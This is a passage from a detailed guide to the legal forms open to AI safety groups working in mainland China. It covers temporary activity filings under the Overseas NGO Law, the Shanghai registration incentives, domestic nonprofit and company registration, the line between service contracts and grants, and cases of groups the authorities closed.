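- any approvals the partner has obtained

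The Beijing official said the agreement need only cover the project's timing, content and funding and comply with the law. Beijing asks for the original proof of the NGO's legal existence once a year, even if the NGO works with several partners. One NGO told ChinaFile that the documents took several weeks to prepare and cost more than $1,000 in fees, including translations. That might be reasonable for a year of joint research but is a lot for an afternoon seminar.

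In principle, the partner only informs the police of the activity, but in practice its supervising authority must also consent. When the partner completes the online form, the system sends it to that authority, which must add its seal. ChinaFile knew of no filing that the police had publicly rejected because of its content. Filings were more likely to stall because the NGO could not find a partner or because the partner's supervising authority would not agree. If the police believe after the filing that the activity breaches the bans in Article 5, Article 17 requires them to tell the partner to stop it.

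The police apply the 15-day rule strictly. The Beijing official said they had no power to shorten the period and had refused many late filings. The only exception is for emergencies such as disaster relief.

Although a temporary activity is limited to one year, an overseas NGO and its partner may sign an agreement for three to five years as long as the partner files again each year. By January 2019, a fair number of overseas NGOs had kept programmes going in this way. The arrangement is less secure than an office, however, because the partner can decline to file in any year and holds the NGO's project money in its own account.

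### How many organisations use each route

Under the old system, only 29 foreign NGOs had offices registered with the Ministry of Civil Affairs in 2015, according to ChinaFile's *What is the Foreign NGO Law*. Many others had registered as businesses. Some reports suggested that the new law would affect more than 7,000 organisations, though nobody had a reliable total.

Some of the first registrations came from organisations that already had official status. The Beijing Normal University specialists counted 99 offices and 76 temporary activities by the end of May 2017. Of the 32 offices that registered that January, 24 had previously come under the civil affairs authorities. By the end of the year there were 305 offices and 494 temporary activities, according to China Development Brief's *Temporary Activities*. The same article reports that Jia Xijin, a professor at Tsinghua University, said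 in a November 2018 talk that temporary activity filings had risen sharply that year while new office registrations had fallen considerably.

Much of that growth seems to have come from organisations that already knew the procedure. The number of overseas NGOs filing for the first time peaked in January 2018 and then declined, according to ChinaFile's *What More Can We Learn about Temporary Activities*, which has data up to June of that year. Some decline was to be expected, because each organisation can file for the first time only once. The decline is also consistent with the difficulty of finding a first partner. ChinaFile reports, based on police data, that new offices and temporary activities both fell in 2020.

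Foreign NGOs registered 62 new offices in 2025, 15 of them in Shanghai. This was a five-year high but far below the 305 registered in 2017, the law's first year. Morgan Lewis counted a total of 728 offices in March 2026, so the total has grown by only about 50 a year since the end of 2017. Morgan Lewis gives no matching figure for temporary activities. In August 2022, ChinaFile closed the project that had tracked them, as it announced in *The Major Questions About China's Foreign NGO Law Are Now Settled* (2022).

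These totals don't show whether any office or filing concerns AI safety. ChinaFile's subject categories include technology but not AI. The police publish the names and scope of work of offices and the names of temporary activities, so a funder can look for precedents. A search for "AI safety" could miss some of them, because an organisation may have described the same work as scientific exchange or technology policy.

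### The Pudong and Lin-gang policies

Two recent policies in Shanghai are meant to make registration easier. The first covers Pudong, a district that includes much of the city's financial industry. The district government issued it in November 2024, and it runs from January 2025 to the end of 2029, according to Shanghai Municipal Government's *Pudong issues regulation to attract intl economic organizations* (2024). It offers set-up grants, rent subsidies and official help in finding a supervising unit, and it allows reasonable fees for nonprofit activities.

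Morgan Lewis says this help effectively removes the main obstacle to registration. That seems too strong for Pudong, where officials can introduce an NGO to a possible supervising unit but the unit still has to agree. The policy also has a narrower purpose than its benefits might suggest. Pudong New Area Commerce Commission's *对浦东新区政协七届四次会议第030号提案的答复* (2025) counts 46 international economic organisations in the district, including the New Development Bank and the Shanghai office of an association of nuclear power operators. It says the district wants economic and technology organisations that fit its industries. A body that writes technical standards for AI would fit that aim better than a think tank concerned with human extinction.

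The second policy goes further, because the authorities of Lin-gang, a special economic area within Pudong, can themselves act as the supervising unit for overseas NGOs in technology and in economic fields other than finance and taxation. Lin-gang Special Area Administration's *Lin-gang issues new policies for international organizations* (2026) lists these NGOs among those eligible for support. For organisations in other fields, Lin-gang officials help coordinate with the relevant Shanghai departments. Lin-gang introduced the policy in January 2026, and it runs until the end of 2028.

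A technical AI safety institute could therefore ask the Lin-gang administration, instead of a ministry, to sponsor it. Lin-gang also offers to reimburse half of certain costs, up to 2 million yuan for global events, and to provide easier access to the international internet for research. An NGO that has filed a temporary activity and is setting up an office can claim the subsidies before the office opens. An institute that refuses government money in order to protect its independence would have to forgo the subsidies.

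Neither policy changes the national law. An NGO in Lin-gang must still register with the Shanghai police, submit yearly plans and reports, and work only within its registered area. It still may not engage in political activity or solicit donations. The Lin-gang authorities take on the same duties as any other supervising unit, so they may be just as cautious about sensitive research. An institute whose main partners are in Beijing should ask at the start whether Lin-gang would agree to its office working in Beijing.

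### A three-day workshop

Suppose an AI safety institute in London, a charity with no mainland office, wants to hold a workshop on testing language models at a Beijing university from 12 to 14 May 2027. It cannot be sure that it counts as an engineering research body under Article 53, so it does not rely on the exemption.

In November 2026 the institute's director writes to a professor at the university, who likes the idea. The university can be the Chinese partner because it is a public institution. The professor cannot, because individuals do not qualify, and her laboratory can only if it has its own registration certificate. She takes the proposal to her department and then to the university office that approves work with overseas NGOs, and asks whether the meeting needs any other official permission. The plan is most likely to fail at this stage, perhaps without a formal refusal, so the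 institute holds off on buying air tickets or announcing the event.

The university agrees in January. The institute has its registration documents notarised, authenticated and translated. The two sides then sign an agreement on the dates, programme and budget, under which the institute will pay 300,000 yuan and the university will lend the rooms. The institute provides a signed and sealed statement of its funding that names the university and the location. The university provides a statement too, even though it is contributing no money, because the police want the amount of funding and the details of its bank account.

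In March the university enters the details on the police website, and the authority above it adds its seal. The university then books an appointment and submits the documents to the Beijing police. The legal deadline is 27 April, but the university aims to finish by the end of March because a mistake discovered in late April could make it miss the deadline. The institute's organisers can use the filing receipt to apply for short-term work permits, which Chinese rules issued in 2017 allow for people in charge of a temporary activity and other important staff. The institute asks the university separately what visas its visiting speakers will need.

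The institute sends the 300,000 yuan to the university's account, and the university records it separately from its other funds. The university pays for the hotel, the meals and the train fares of Chinese participants. The institute's staff do not pay these bills with a company card, because that would bypass the approved account.

The workshop takes place under the name on the filing. On the second day, a participant suggests adding a fourth day at a company in Shanghai. The organisers decline because the filing does not cover that date or place. They also do not sign up mainland participants as members of the institute, because Article 28 prohibits it.

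The university has until 13 June to send the police a closing report, on an official form, that describes how the workshop went and how the two sides spent the money. About 40,000 yuan is left over. The institute would like the professor's laboratory to keep it for further research, but Article 23 allows the money to be used only for the purposes in the agreement. The two sides should have decided in January what to do with any surplus. To hold the workshop again in May 2028, the university will have to file again, even if the agreement already covers a second year.

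## Registering a domestic nonprofit

The London institute's workshop could go ahead because a university agreed to act as the Chinese partner. An independent AI safety group can fill that role only if it registers as a social organisation, either as an association, a social service organisation or a foundation. Each form has its own regulation, and a team of eight researchers could meet the conditions for one but fall far short of those for the other two.

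### Choosing a form

An association suits researchers from several institutions who want a learned society for AI safety. The 2016 text of the State Council's association regulation (*社会团体登记管理条例*) requires an association to have at least 50 individual members, 30 institutional members, or 50 members in total if it has both kinds. It also needs a fixed address, suitable full-time staff and funds of at least 30,000 yuan, or 100,000 yuan if it is national. At about 7.1 yuan to the dollar, the rate ICNL uses for charitable trusts, these sums are roughly $4,200 and $14,100, not the $2,800 and $9,500 that ICNL gives.

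The funding requirement is easier to meet than the membership requirement. Fifty people willing to join a new AI safety body may be hard to find in a small field, and the founders then have to share control with them. Under Beijing's model charter for associations, for example, the members or their delegates adopt the charter.

The State Council revised the association regulation in March 2026. Xinhua's *Chinese premier signs decree to revise regulations on registration administration* (2026) and LexisNexis' *State Council to Revise Administrative Regulations on the Registration of Social Organizations* (2026) describe changes to how trade associations merge and close, and to how associations settle debts and deregister. Neither mentions a change to the membership or asset conditions, so those probably still apply, though some article numbers may have changed.

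A social service organisation has no members, so it is the obvious form for the team of eight, whether they do research, test models or run courses. The figures for associations don't apply to it. It has its own interim regulation from 1998, which Guizhou's civil affairs department was still applying in a January 2026 inspection guide. A founder should ask the local civil affairs department what assets it expects before raising money. The assets must also come from non-state sources, so researchers leaving a university laboratory would need to check who owns the equipment they plan to take.

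A foundation suits a donor who wants to make grants. The State Council published a revised foundation regulation, *基金会管理条例* (2026), in November 2026, effective 1 January 2027. Under it, a foundation needs 2 million yuan (about $280,000) in fully paid-in cash to register with a city, 4 million with a province and 20 million with the Ministry of Civil Affairs. Beijing and Shanghai rank as provinces, so a foundation there would presumably need 4 million. The main founder must also head the first board, and government organs may not found a foundation.

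| | Association | Social service organisation | Foundation (from 2027) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best suited to | A society of researchers | Research, model testing or training | Making grants |
| Members | 50 individuals, 30 institutions, or a mix of at least 50 | None | None |
| Minimum funds | 30,000 yuan, or 100,000 if national | Ask the local civil affairs department | 2 million, 4 million or 20 million yuan |

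Foundations are not allowed to fund profit-making activity, according to Beijing Youth Daily's *《基金会管理条例》明年1月1日起施行* (2026). This could make it awkward for them to support an AI safety group registered as a company, even one that makes no profit. A donor who does not want to run an organisation can set up a charitable trust and file it with the civil affairs department to qualify for tax benefits. ICNL counts 1,655 such trusts at the end of 2023, holding a total of 6.52 billion yuan.

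Researchers who want to set up an international society headquartered in China face a separate procedure. Tang (2026) reports in *Registration Guide for Int'l Science Organizations* that the Ministry of Civil Affairs, the Ministry of Science and Technology and the China Association for Science and Technology issued a guideline in July 2026 for international science and technology organisations that register with the civil affairs ministry.

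### Getting approval

Under the ordinary procedure, the founder must first find a supervising unit. A science and technology department would be a natural choice for a group that tests models, and an education department for one that mainly teaches. ICNL reports that groups without strong government connections have had difficulty finding a supervising unit, especially in sensitive fields. Departments have little reason to agree, because the association regulation requires the supervising unit to vet the association's application, oversee its work, review its annual report and help with any investigation of it, all without charging a fee.

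During the search, and until an association is registered, its founders may do nothing in its name except prepare for registration. If they are already running courses or publishing reports under that name, the authorities can close it down. The foundation regulation has a similar rule and also forbids founders to advertise the planned foundation or its fundraising to the public.

Once the supervising unit agrees in writing, the founder applies to the civil affairs department. The application for an association includes:

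- the supervising unit's approval
- proof of funds and of the right to use the premises
- details of the founders and the proposed leaders
- a draft charter

The department has 60 days to decide whether to register an association. For a foundation, it has 30 days, which it can extend by up to 30 more. It can also call in reviewers for a foundation's application, and the time they take does not count towards the limit. It must give reasons if it refuses.

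If an area already has an association with a similar scope, the department may refuse to register another that it considers unnecessary. This could be a particular problem for AI safety groups, because the department might decide that they can discuss safety within a city's general AI association. The founders would then have to show that their work is different, for instance because they test for dangerous capabilities and the existing association mostly promotes the industry.

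The charter defines what the organisation may do by stating its purpose, its scope of work and, for an association, the area where it will operate. An association that goes beyond its scope risks a warning, an order to stop work or replace the people responsible, and in serious cases the loss of its registration. The authorities can also confiscate any money it earned from the unauthorised work and fine it up to five times that amount. A charter that covers only "research on AI technology" would put a group at risk of penalties if it began to train officials or advise on regulation. It is better to name research, testing, teaching, publishing and international exchange at the start. A longer list gives the supervising unit more to object to, but adding an activity later requires the consent of both that unit and the civil affairs department.

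The foundation regulation also requires every charter to commit the foundation to the Communist Party's overall leadership and to set out how a Party organisation will work within it, including its duties and resources. Beijing's model charter for associations has a similar clause. According to ICNL, social organisations of all kinds have had to begin this "Party construction" when they register since 2016. In 2023 the Party leadership announced a new central department to oversee it. It is unclear from the rules how much a Party organisation would affect a small team's choice of research topics, but its members would at least have a formal channel for raising objections.

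### Running a registered organisation

The organisation can use its registration certificate to have an official seal made and open a bank account. An association reports the design of the seal and the account number to the civil affairs department. A foundation reports them to its supervising unit as well, and must register for tax and social insurance.

Each year an association sends a report on its work to its supervising unit by 31 March and, once the unit has approved it, to the civil affairs department by 31 May. Ministry of Civil Affairs measures on annual inspections, in force since January 2026, extend the inspection to the sources of an association's funds and how it spent them. The association must also submit an account of its Party work with the report. An association that registered less than six months before the end of the year can skip that year's inspection. Social service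 organisations must also report annually, and according to the Guizhou guide, those that refuse inspection can lose their registration.

Associations must also tell their supervising unit what donations and grants they receive and how they use them, and publish this information. They should set pay for full-time staff with reference to state rules for public institutions. This could make it hard to recruit machine learning engineers, who could earn much more at an AI company.

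The association regulation forbids regional branches, and ICNL reports that the rules for social service organisations also rule out offices in other regions. An association may still set up a branch devoted to a subject, such as a committee on model testing, but the branch has no separate legal status and may not set up branches of its own. New ministry measures took effect in August 2026. According to the South Korean newspaper Segye Ilbo, they keep the ban on regional branches and also prohibit branches with largely the same members or nearly the same scope. The measures also restrict the use of words such as "China", "global" and "international" without approval.

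A Beijing association that wants a permanent presence in Shanghai therefore has two main choices. Its Shanghai members can found a separate association, which needs its own members, funds and approval. Or the founders can plan from the start for an association that covers both cities. It would have to register with the Ministry of Civil Affairs, the authority directly above both cities, but the minimum funding would still be only 30,000 yuan.

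### Registering without a supervising unit

Many founders hoped a new regulation would remove the need for a supervising unit. The Ministry of Civil Affairs published a draft on 3 August 2018 and gave the public until 1 September to comment, according to China Development Brief's *The new draft on the registration of social organisations* (2018). The draft combined the three regulations on associations, social service organisations and foundations into one. It would have let four kinds of organisation, including science and technology groups, register directly with the civil affairs department. ICNL's *China* (2025) describes these groups as ones that "engage in academic research and exchange activities" in natural science and engineering.

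In 2019 the ministry planned to submit the draft to the State Council. China Development Brief's *Draft of new regulations on the registration of social organizations* (2019) concluded that the draft would soon take effect, but it did not. ICNL suggests that political leaders had come to prefer tighter control, and that the Ministry of Justice's involvement may also have slowed the work.

The combined regulation drafted in 2018 is now unlikely to appear in that form. In 2026 the State Council instead revised the existing regulations on associations (in March) and foundations (in October), and left the 1998 rules on social service organisations in place. LexisNexis lists no provision on direct registration among the March changes. The revised foundation regulation allows direct registration only for foundations that help the poor, the old, the disabled, the sick, orphans or needy students,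 or that provide disaster relief, so a foundation for AI safety research would still need a supervising unit. According to ICNL, the 2018 draft would have let most foundations register directly.

Local practice is more permissive. In March 2024, Shanghai's Civil Affairs Bureau renewed rules that let the same four kinds of organisation apply directly to city and district civil affairs departments. The rules' definition of a science and technology group closely matches the one in the 2018 draft and covers only natural science and engineering. A team that studies how to test or control language models therefore has a good case for registering this way, either as an association or as a social service organisation, but a team that compares AI laws does not.

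The Shanghai rules make an exception for work that touches on national security, but it appears in the definition of trade associations, not the one for science groups. Read literally, the exception would not stop an AI safety group from registering directly. An official who regards AI safety as a security matter might still want a government department to take responsibility for the group.

Beijing also lets some associations register directly, without a supervising unit. The notes to its model charter include instructions for these associations to delete the clauses on supervising units, with guidance from civil affairs staff. It is unclear from the notes whether an AI safety group could register this way. Asking the civil affairs department first could save a founder in Beijing months of looking for a sponsor.

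Direct registration removes one body's power to block the application, but the organisation remains under official oversight. Under the foundation regulation, a foundation that registers directly must name a government department responsible for its field. Shanghai still expects applicants to first obtain any licence their field requires.

### Charitable status

A nonprofit can apply for charitable status when it registers or at any time afterwards. To qualify under the Charity Law, it must have charitable aims, no profit motive, and basics such as a charter, assets and a governing structure. The legislature amended the law in December 2023, and the changes took effect on 5 September 2024. The most useful change for a small group is that it can now apply to raise money from the public one year after gaining charitable status, instead of two. The revised foundation regulation uses the same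 period.

AI safety research fits the law's list of charitable activities fairly well. A group that tests models could cite the promotion of science, and a group that runs courses could cite the promotion of education. Unlike the Shanghai rules on direct registration, the list does not limit science to natural science and engineering, so a policy institute could argue that its research also counts, although an official might see it as advocacy.

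The law's list of charitable activities ends with "other public interest activities", which could cover almost any AI safety work. This category is a weaker basis for an application because officials decide what counts as the public interest. The law also mentions preventing "pollution and other public hazards", which could describe the harms that worry AI safety researchers, but the phrase is in a clause about protecting the environment. A founder would do better to describe the work in the charter as scientific research or education. Whatever the category, the law forbids charitable activities that endanger national security.

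Few nonprofits hold the status, and even a group that qualifies may not want it. Groups that hold it must limit their management costs and publish information. The right to raise money from the public may not be worth this extra work for a research team funded by two or three large grants, but a foundation that hopes to attract thousands of small donors has more to gain from it.

### What registration brings and what it costs

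For most AI safety groups, the largest benefit of registering is that they no longer need a university to agree to each foreign-funded project and hold the funds. A registered group has this benefit even without charitable status.

According to ICNL, a social organisation needs an official rating of at least 3A, on a scale that runs up to 5A, before its donors can claim a tax deduction. It must also keep to the Charity Law's limits on spending and management costs. Under the ministry's 2026 rating measures, an organisation can first apply for a rating two years after it registers, so donors to a group that registers in January 2027 could not claim the deduction until at least January 2029. A rating lasts five years, but the tax qualification has to be renewed every three. The measures also encourage organisations rated 3A or above to take on government contracts, which could suit a group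 that evaluates models for public agencies.

In return, the group accepts supervision of its foreign contacts. Song, in *2025年社会组织管理重要政策解读*, a training presentation for nonprofits in Sichuan, lists special reviews of foreign-related activities among a supervising unit's duties, alongside reviews of Party work and a system for reporting major matters. A group that registers to work with foreign partners may therefore find that its supervising unit can delay or stop the work.

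ICNL describes cases in which officials questioned the appointment of directors and senior staff, closely managed banking arrangements or used tax law to investigate a group's work. Since 2018 nonprofits have also had official credit records. A poor record can put an organisation on a blacklist, which brings closer supervision and makes it harder to apply for funding. These powers are more likely to affect a group that wants to criticise official policy or publish test results that embarrass a leading Chinese developer than one that runs technical courses.

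### Staying unregistered

The association regulation exempts a group from registration if a university, company or other institution has approved it and it operates only inside that institution. An AI safety society at Tsinghua that has the university's permission and meets on campus can therefore operate lawfully without registering. A network of students from five universities is not exempt, because it extends beyond any single institution.

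If a group outside the exemption acts as an association without registering, the authorities can close it and confiscate its illegal property. The police can also penalise the people involved, even if their conduct is not a crime.

According to ICNL, a March 2021 notice on eliminating the "breeding grounds" of illegal social organisations calls on companies, public institutions, registered nonprofits, the media, internet platforms, financial institutions and Party members not to associate with such organisations. A group can therefore face obstacles even if no official acts against it. A bank may decline to open an account, a platform may remove the group's page, or a hotel may cancel a conference booking. A professor who belongs to the Party has a reason to turn down an invitation to speak.

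The danger grows as a group becomes more visible. A dozen friends who meet in a flat to read AI alignment papers need no bank account and would not normally call themselves an organisation. If they adopt a name, sell tickets to a public event and collect money for a research programme, they will need banks, platforms and venues to do business with them, and will look much more like the organisations the notice describes.

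## Registering as a company

A student network that spreads beyond one campus can also gain legal status by registering as a company, which needs no supervising unit. The market regulator cannot refuse to register a company because the city already has a similar one. Under a State Council regulation in force since March 2022, the regulator checks only whether the documents are complete and in the proper form. If they are, it should register the company on the spot or within three working days, with up to three more in a complicated case. An association can wait 60 days for a decision on its registration.

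A limited liability company can have between one and 50 shareholders. A team of eight researchers, far too few to form an association, could own one jointly, or the founder could own it alone. Most companies have no minimum capital requirement. Since July 2024, however, shareholders of a new company have had to pay in the capital they pledge within five years, so a founder who pledges 10 million yuan to impress clients must pay the full amount in that time.

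A company can set its own salaries, which helps if it wants to hire machine learning engineers. It can open a branch in Shanghai, which a Beijing association is not allowed to do. It can also sign contracts to test a model, train a developer's staff or write a briefing. The government can be a customer too, because the 2020 rules on government purchases of services, which ICNL lists among the sector's main regulations, cover enterprises as well as social organisations. Earning income is more awkward for nonprofits. ICNL notes that the 2018 draft regulation on social organisations drew criticism for prohibiting them from "for-profit, business activities".

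A company also has no supervising unit that can hold up a foreign visit or a joint project. It still has to keep to the business scope on its public registration and get separate permits for some activities, such as publishing a journal. If a Party organisation forms in the company, the Company Law requires the company to provide the conditions for it to work. Unlike a foundation, a private company does not have to write the Party's leadership into its articles of association.

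### What the company gives up

A company cannot obtain charitable status or appeal to the public for donations in its own name, and its donors cannot claim the tax deduction for charitable gifts. A wealthy individual who wants to support AI safety research therefore has a reason to give to a qualified foundation instead. The lack of a charitable deduction does not affect an AI developer that hires the company to test a model, because the developer can deduct the fee as an ordinary business expense.

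A company can owe tax on a donation before spending it, because the Enterprise Income Tax Law counts donations as income in the year they arrive. The standard rate is 25 per cent of profit, although small companies with taxable profits of up to 3 million yuan pay an effective 5 per cent until the end of 2027. Suppose a group with no other income or costs receives 2 million yuan in December for research it will do the following year. It owes 100,000 yuan for the year of the donation at the small-company rate, or 500,000 at the standard rate. The next year's spending produces a loss, which the company can set against later profits but cannot use to recover the tax it has paid. A registered nonprofit can avoid this problem if it qualifies for tax exemption, which is not automatic.

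A company cannot be the Chinese partner in a temporary activity, which is the most serious limit for a group with supporters abroad. It can work on a foreign-funded project as a contractor to the university or nonprofit that files the project, but it then depends on that partner's goodwill.

Outsiders also have less assurance about how a company will use its money, because shareholders may normally take the profits, sell the business or change its purpose. A founder can write limits into the articles of association, and some local governments certify companies that make such commitments. Changping District's draft rules for part of northern Beijing, *昌平区回天地区社会企业认证与扶持办法*, define a social enterprise as a company that puts social benefit first and reinvests its profits in its social aims. They exclude companies with a record of dishonesty or irregular operation in the previous three years. Such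 certification may reassure a client, but it does not make a company a nonprofit or eligible to file a temporary activity.

### When a payment is a sale and when it is a grant

The company form works best when the money comes from ordinary customers, and is harder to use when the payer is an overseas NGO. In that case, a foundation in Washington and a company in Beijing may be tempted to sign a service contract instead of a grant agreement so that a project can go ahead.

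Such a contract has to comply with the law's bans on funding profit-making activity and on funding or commissioning mainland work without a registration or filing. Morgan Lewis warns clients about both bans, but its guidance does not discuss how to tell a purchase from a grant. The law defines neither term, so arguments on each side have to rest on its wording and on ordinary commercial practice.

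The company's best argument is that buying its services is different from funding it. The buyer receives a service worth what it paid, and the company would do the same work for any other client. Article 3 of the Overseas NGO Law also describes the activities it permits as ones that benefit the public. A foreign charity that pays a Beijing agency to translate a contract is meeting its own needs, not running a public-benefit programme in China. If the law covered such purchases, a foundation could not pay a Beijing lawyer for legal advice.

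An official could answer that Article 9 covers both commissioning and funding, including disguised forms of either. AI safety research in Beijing is the kind of scientific work that Article 3 describes, whatever the parties call the payment. This answer is hard to rebut, because proving that the contract was a real sale may only prove that the foundation commissioned the work. The argument from translation and legal advice is much weaker for a study that the foundation wants in order to advance its mission.

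If the police or tax authorities did look at a contract, they would first examine what the company had promised to deliver. A contract to run a fixed set of tests on two named models and hand over the results by 1 June looks like a purchase, while one to "support research on AI safety" for a year looks like a grant, even if the company sends a report at the end.

The price would matter too. If the company charges AI developers 200,000 yuan for an evaluation and a foundation 1.5 million for the same one, the extra 1.3 million looks like a gift. Many AI safety services have no established market price, so a company without other clients would have to justify its fee using the number of days worked and normal consultancy rates. The terms of payment are also evidence, because a customer usually pays some or all of the fee after accepting the work, while a grant often arrives in advance to cover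 salaries.

Ownership of the results is especially awkward for AI safety work. A buyer normally receives the results or an exclusive right to use them, but foundations in this field often want research published for everyone. An official might reasonably ask why a customer would pay full price for something its competitors could read for free. Keeping the research private would make the contract look more like a sale but could defeat the foundation's purpose in paying for it.

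A grantee usually chooses its own questions, while a customer sets a specification and can reject poor work. A foundation that writes the test plan and reviews drafts therefore has good evidence that it was buying a service, but that control also leaves it with the weakest defence against the charge that it commissioned an activity in the mainland.

| Arrangement | Likely position under the Overseas NGO Law |
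|---|---|
| A foreign AI company pays for tests of its own model | Outside the law, because the buyer is not a nonprofit |
| A foreign foundation buys a subscription at the price everyone pays | Probably an ordinary sale |
| The foundation orders a private study at the company's usual rate | A real sale, but possibly a commissioned activity |
| The foundation pays the team's salaries for a year and receives a public report | A grant under another name |
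| A university files the foundation's project and hires the company to do part of it | Lawful if the filing covers the work and the service is real |

These are interpretations of the text, and an official could disagree with any of the middle three. The parties should at least describe the payment consistently. China has had separate foreign exchange rules for donations since a December 2009 notice, so the company's bank may ask whether money from abroad is a donation or a fee. A company that describes the payment differently to the bank and the tax office weakens its case. A sham sale also creates a new offence, because the company has issued a tax invoice for a service it did not provide.

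The last arrangement in the table is the safest for a foundation that wants a company's help, but it can also be abused. If the university adds nothing and passes on the whole budget, the company is in effect the foundation's grantee. The arrangement is easier to defend if the university runs the research and buys something it lacks, such as the company's testing software.

### What Concordia AI says about its form and income

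Concordia AI's spring 2024 report on AI safety in China describes the organisation as a "certified social enterprise based in Beijing" and the only one in the country that focuses on AI safety and governance. Concordia AI's event page *AI Governance in Singapore* says it has offices in Beijing and Singapore. Neither document gives the Beijing organisation's registered name or legal form, or names the body that certified it.

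Concordia AI's legal form remains unconfirmed. The Centre for the Governance of AI lists Tse as founder and chief executive of "Concordia Consulting" but does not explain how that is related to Concordia AI. It could be an earlier name or a separate business. Nothing connects Concordia AI's social enterprise certificate with Changping, where a certified enterprise would be a company because the district's draft allows only companies to apply and the district encourages suitable nonprofits to convert. Other schemes may have different rules. A funder could check by asking for the registration document, which would be a business licence from the market regulator for a company or a certificate from the civil affairs department for a nonprofit.

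Tse said in a podcast interview, The Cognitive Revolution's *Chinese AI*, that the organisation's staff advise government bodies, help AI companies write and apply safety frameworks, and sit on national committees that set AI safety standards. Tse did not say which of these services clients pay for.

Concordia AI also publishes an annual report on AI safety in China, and in July 2025 it released a similar one on Singapore. As part of its joint work with Shanghai AI Laboratory, its staff contributed to a technical report on tests of more than 20 models for seven kinds of risk. According to its newsletter, it launched the second version of its Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform on 19 July 2026.

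The clearest information about income is a conflict-of-interest statement in the spring 2024 report. It discloses that Concordia AI had received consulting fees from companies in mainland China, Hong Kong and Singapore, and describes these dealings as unrelated to the report. The statement does not name the clients or give the amounts of the fees or their share of income, and it does not mention foundation grants.

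Concordia AI could charge fees as either a company or a registered nonprofit, so the fees do not show how it is registered. Its account of the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024 says it was one of ten academic and civil society organisations invited by the hosts, but a company with a public mission could have been invited too. Readers of its model evaluations would benefit more from knowing whether any of the developers it tests are also clients. The 2024 statement does not settle this, because it is older than the monitoring platform and names no companies.

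### Two companies the authorities closed

Two well-known Beijing organisations worked through companies until the authorities intervened. The scholar Xu Zhiyong and several colleagues founded the Open Constitution Initiative (Gongmeng), a legal research and aid group, in 2003. The people it helped included parents whose babies had fallen ill from contaminated milk powder. In July 2009, according to press reports at the time, the Beijing tax authorities ordered its company to pay about 1.4 million yuan in back taxes and fines in a case over grants from Yale Law School. Civil affairs officials closed its legal research centre because the centre had not registered separately. Police then held Xu for more than three weeks on suspicion of tax evasion before releasing him on bail.

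Xu's supporters saw the case as punishment for the group's legal work, and his detention over a tax dispute gives that view some force. But the dispute over the grants gave officials a separate legal ground, so they did not need to mention that work. An AI safety company can protect itself against a similar tax charge by recording every grant as income and paying the tax. It would still face a problem under the Overseas NGO Law, which now applies, because the law's exemption for exchanges between schools would not cover a foreign university's grant to a consulting company.

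The Unirule Institute of Economics was a think tank that operated through a consulting company. Mao Yushi, Sheng Hong and other economists founded it in 1993, and it became known for arguing for free markets and criticising the privileges of state-owned firms. It lost its office in the summer of 2018 in a dispute with the landlord, and that October officials in Beijing revoked the consulting company's business licence. The institute announced in August 2019 that it would close, after the authorities had declared it an unregistered organisation.

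Unirule's case shows how much a research group registered as a company depends on its business licence. Without a valid one, the company cannot go on trading, so it can no longer sign contracts, invoice clients or employ researchers in the normal way. The case also shows that officials can accept that a consulting company exists and still treat the research institute behind it, with its own name and public events, as an unregistered organisation.

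An AI safety group has reasons to expect better treatment than the two closed groups received. The Open Constitution Initiative took up complaints against officials, and Unirule attacked a central part of economic policy, while the Party leadership has itself called for oversight of AI safety. A company that tests models for paying clients also looks much like any other technology consultancy. It looks more like the two closed groups if it depends on foreign grants, publishes under the name of an unregistered institute, or campaigns against a government policy. A founder can change the first two, which are matters of legal form, before anyone objects to the research.

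### Selling shares

A company can also raise money by selling shares, which no nonprofit can do. This could suit a business that sells testing software, since investors might expect it to grow with the AI industry. It is much less suitable for a group that publishes policy reports at a loss. Investors may press the company to favour profitable clients over public research. If an AI developer buys a stake, the company would have a conflict of interest when evaluating that developer's models.

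A foreign foundation cannot get around the Overseas NGO Law by buying shares in a Chinese company. The law's ban on funding profit-making activity is harder to avoid with an investment than with a research grant. A commercial investment fund is not an overseas NGO, but it faces other restrictions. The 2024 edition of China's list of sectors closed to foreign investors includes social surveys and research institutes in the humanities and social sciences. A company that tests models would probably fall outside both categories, while one that studies AI policy or polls the public might not.

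American investment has become especially uncertain. In 2026 Bloomberg News, citing people familiar with the matter, reported that China's state planner, the National Development and Reform Commission, and other regulators had told several private technology firms to reject US investment unless they had explicit approval. The firms included leading AI start-ups. The following month, commission spokesperson Li Chao said it had "never required Chinese technology companies not to accept foreign investment", according to a Reuters report in The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper. Li added that foreign investment must comply with Chinese law and must not harm national security or interests.

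The two accounts conflict less than they appear to. Bloomberg described an instruction to particular firms about American investors, with an exception for approved deals. Li denied a requirement to refuse foreign investment, which would be broader than the instruction Bloomberg described, and kept national security as a ground for objecting to such investment. The denial may still be accurate, since Bloomberg cited anonymous sources and no written instruction is public.

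In the month of Bloomberg's report, the government also ordered the American company Meta to unwind its purchase of Manus, a Chinese AI start-up, showing that it would act even after a deal. That was a takeover of a whole company, so it is weak evidence of how officials would treat a small American stake in a testing firm. Neither Bloomberg's report, as Reuters summarises it, nor the denial mentions AI safety groups.

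Such a group might still attract attention because of its clients. A company that tests unreleased Chinese models may hold information about their weaknesses, and a developer could refuse to share a model with it if an American fund were a shareholder. The founder would have trouble getting the investment approved in advance. If the reported instruction exists, the company may need approval under a rule the state planner denies having made, and there is no published procedure for applying.

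## Working under a Chinese institution and raising Chinese money

An AI safety group that can find neither investors nor a supervising unit can still work under an institution that already has legal status, an official seal and a bank account. It could become a centre inside a university, join a project with a state laboratory, form a committee of an industry association, or set up a named fund under a registered foundation. No AI safety group in the mainland appears to have published a hosting agreement, so outsiders must infer who controls what from the general rules for each kind of host and from ordinary practice.

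### How each arrangement works

A research centre inside a university normally has no legal personality of its own, so the university signs its contracts, receives its grants and employs its staff, often on fixed-term contracts that end when a project's funding does. The director chooses the research from day to day, but other offices have to approve contracts, spending and invitations to foreigners. Tsinghua University's Institute for AI International Governance (I-AIIG), led by the policy scholar Xue Lan, is one such centre. *Chinese AISI Counterparts* (Elmgren and Guest, 2024) describes it as a policy research institute within the university.

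Even a short meeting can involve many university offices. Peking University planned a three-hour English-language roundtable on AI governance for 9 November 2025. The announcement lists three university units as hosts and four more as co-organisers, including the international cooperation and personnel departments. Registration was mainly for the university's staff and students, and anyone else had to arrange their own entry to the campus. An independent group could hold a similar meeting in a hotel and consult fewer people, but the invitation would not carry the university's name.

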